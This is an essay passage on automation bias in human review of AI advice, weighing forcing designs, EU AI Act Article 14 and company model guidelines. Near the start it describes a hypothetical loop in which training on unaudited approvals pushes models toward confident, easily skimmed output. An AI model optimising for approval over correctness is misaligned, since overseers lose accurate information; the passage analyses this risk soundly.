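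Mitchell and colleagues describe another feedback loop, this one involving the developer. Tired operators approve output that is confident and easy to skim. If the developer treats those approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version will produce more of that output. They present this as a risk, not something they have observed. The loop depends on training with unaudited approvals, so developers can avoid it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the decision was right.

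Some people expect users to adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an AI agent's actions is harder than evaluating a document. That is a fair answer for agents but a weaker one for advisory tools, whose output operators evaluate much as they would a search result.

### What the alternatives cost

The ​easiest drawback to measure is the extra time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 19.6 seconds longer per decision than those given only a recommendation, or about 5.4 hours longer over 1,000 decisions. For the California grid reviewers, who handle some 700 requests a day, the same difference would add 3.8 hours a day, about a tenth of their present time.

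The benefit of those hours depends on the tool's error rate. In the experiment on meals, cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. The table applies these changes, and Benk and Miller's extra time, to 1,000 decisions.

| Tool is wrong in | Extra errors caught | Right answers lost | Extra time per error caught | A missed error must be worse than a lost right answer by a factor of |
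|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 19 | 45 | 17 minutes | 2.4 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 48 | 34 minutes | 5 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 50 | 2.9 hours | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 50 | 29 hours | 263 |

The figures combine two experiments with members of the public, so they are only a rough guide. Professionals might reject good advice less often, and a better design might take less time. But the pattern would hold even with fairly large changes in the numbers. If a tool errs once in a thousand cases, it is very hard to justify slowing every decision to catch those errors.

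Defenders of such a step may answer that it keeps people able to work when the tool fails. If the tool were unavailable in 2% of 1,000 cases and operators' unaided accuracy had fallen by ten percentage points, they would make two more errors. But practising without the tool can also cause errors. In Norway, the share of examinations in which the less experienced doctors found polyps was about eight percentage points higher with detection software than before they had it. If operators with a similar gap did 50 of the 1,000 cases without the tool for practice, they would make four more errors in those cases to avoid two when the tool is unavailable.

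The fallback argument is therefore strong only where outages are common or the cases that arise during them are serious. Both can be true in a control room, because a storm that cuts the network connection may also cause the grid's worst problems of the year. If operators gave their own answer before running the tool, they would also avoid most of the drawbacks of practice, though it would still take extra time.

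### Where each design fits

Wood and Rebera suggest treating practical judgement as a finite resource. If that is right, an employer who demands careful thought on every case will run out of it before the case that needs it. The costs above point the same way, and suggest roughly this division:

| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| Errors are rare, mild and reversible, and the tool is clearly better than the operator | A plain recommendation, or automation with spot checks |
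| The answer is hard to find but easy to check | A recommendation with the decisive check marked on the same screen |
| The operator has a minute or two | Findings collected as they arrive, followed by a recommendation |
| Errors are uncommon and software can predict fairly well where they fall | A recommendation, with warnings only on suspect cases |
| A mistake is grave, there is time, and operator and tool are about equally good | Separate judgements, compared afterwards |
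| The user is still learning the job | The user's own answer or a hint first, the tool's answer later |

Selective warnings probably suit most outage requests in California. The decision to release pump A is closer to a case for separate judgements, because nobody can quickly reassemble a pump when its partner overheats. Where a plan works only if the operator follows every step, the display should show that condition, whichever design it uses.

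The situations overlap, and the stakes alone don't determine which design is best. When a decision is grave and the tool is far better than the doctor, withholding the tool's answer is a poor choice, because the patient is harmed if the doctor gets it wrong alone. The doctor can still answer first, as long as the tool's answer arrives in time to change the decision. A trainee on a dangerous case should likewise see the tool's answer before acting, and can practise without it on cases whose outcome is already known.

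Employers often don't know their tool's error rate, and without it they can't use the table. They could have staff judge a random sample of cases before seeing the tool's output, and they could establish the right answers later. This would measure the tool's errors and the staff's unaided accuracy, and give staff some practice.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay alert to automation bias, the Act's term for relying too readily on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

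These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, confirms the December 2027 date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

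Even then, Article 14 of the Act will require suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They fear that suppliers will simply notify people that the bias exists. The cockpit experiments suggest that this would achieve little, since putting the word "Verify" beside every direction did not reliably reduce errors. Suppliers also can't control an operator's workload or working conditions. Those depend on the organisation that uses the tool, which must assign oversight to competent people but has no matching duty under Article 14 to make them aware of the bias.

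Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to read the article as requiring measures that work, and they want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on current research. Most of those standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

A stricter rule could also backfire, because a supplier worried about compliance might attach doubts to every output, and operators would then reject more good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the people affected by those decisions would bear some of the harm. They suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that machines don't make the decisions.

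Article 14 comes closest to requiring separate judgement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this is considered disproportionate under the law. But the system has already proposed the match, so they may all start from the same suggestion. The article doesn't mention loss of skill, although the European Parliament had warned during drafting that people would miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

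### What AI companies tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and both address dependence. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic issued in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith consider reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Reliance may not be acceptable if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. They also warn that technology can easily serve people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment".

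The same document lists excessive warnings and needless clarifying questions among the faults Claude should avoid. That is sensible for most users, but it conflicts with designs that interrupt people on purpose. A hospital that wants its doctors to answer before the AI does will probably have to build that step itself.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and reports that OpenAI has added default behaviours to support it. The change may be smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the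 previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

When a doctor wants a one-line answer, the intent is clear, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. But supporting the doctor's ability to reason might mean showing the evidence first. Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement doesn't resolve this conflict either, because the doctor might endorse the shortcut after long reflection even though the patient bears the risk.

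### When the user prefers the quick answer

People deciding about their own affairs should generally get the kind of help they ask for. Someone choosing a film, or writing a program for personal use, bears most of the consequences of never learning to do it alone. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect users' decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". But an operator's decisions affect patients, passengers or electricity customers who had no say in the design, so the operator's preference alone can't settle the choice of design.

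The employer won't necessarily choose better, because it sees the hours saved this month, while the loss of skill may take years to appear and may fall on someone else's budget. The tool's supplier has even less reason to slow people down. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to reduce reliance on their products, and call for public information and regulation. They also propose "critical AI feedback", output meant to strengthen users' memory, attention and reflection.

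A search of the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling. The search mostly left out conferences on how people use computers, which publish much of the work on over-reliance. So the subject is less neglected than those counts make it look, though the engineers who build the models may rarely come across it.

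A workable arrangement would have the employer set the design for each class of case, based on measured results and with the profession's standards as a minimum. Operators could skip the extra step in individual cases, since they know when a patient can't wait, and the system would record each skip. Trainees would have less freedom to skip it, because they can't yet tell what they are failing to learn.

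Recording also has dangers. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that quick approvals count against them can leave the screen open for another minute.

Frequent skipping may also mean that the step is useless. An employer can test this by assigning the step at random and planting errors, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a patient or a live system. If operators catch as many errors without the step as with it, and do as well in later tests without the tool, they were right to prefer the quick answer and the employer should remove the step.
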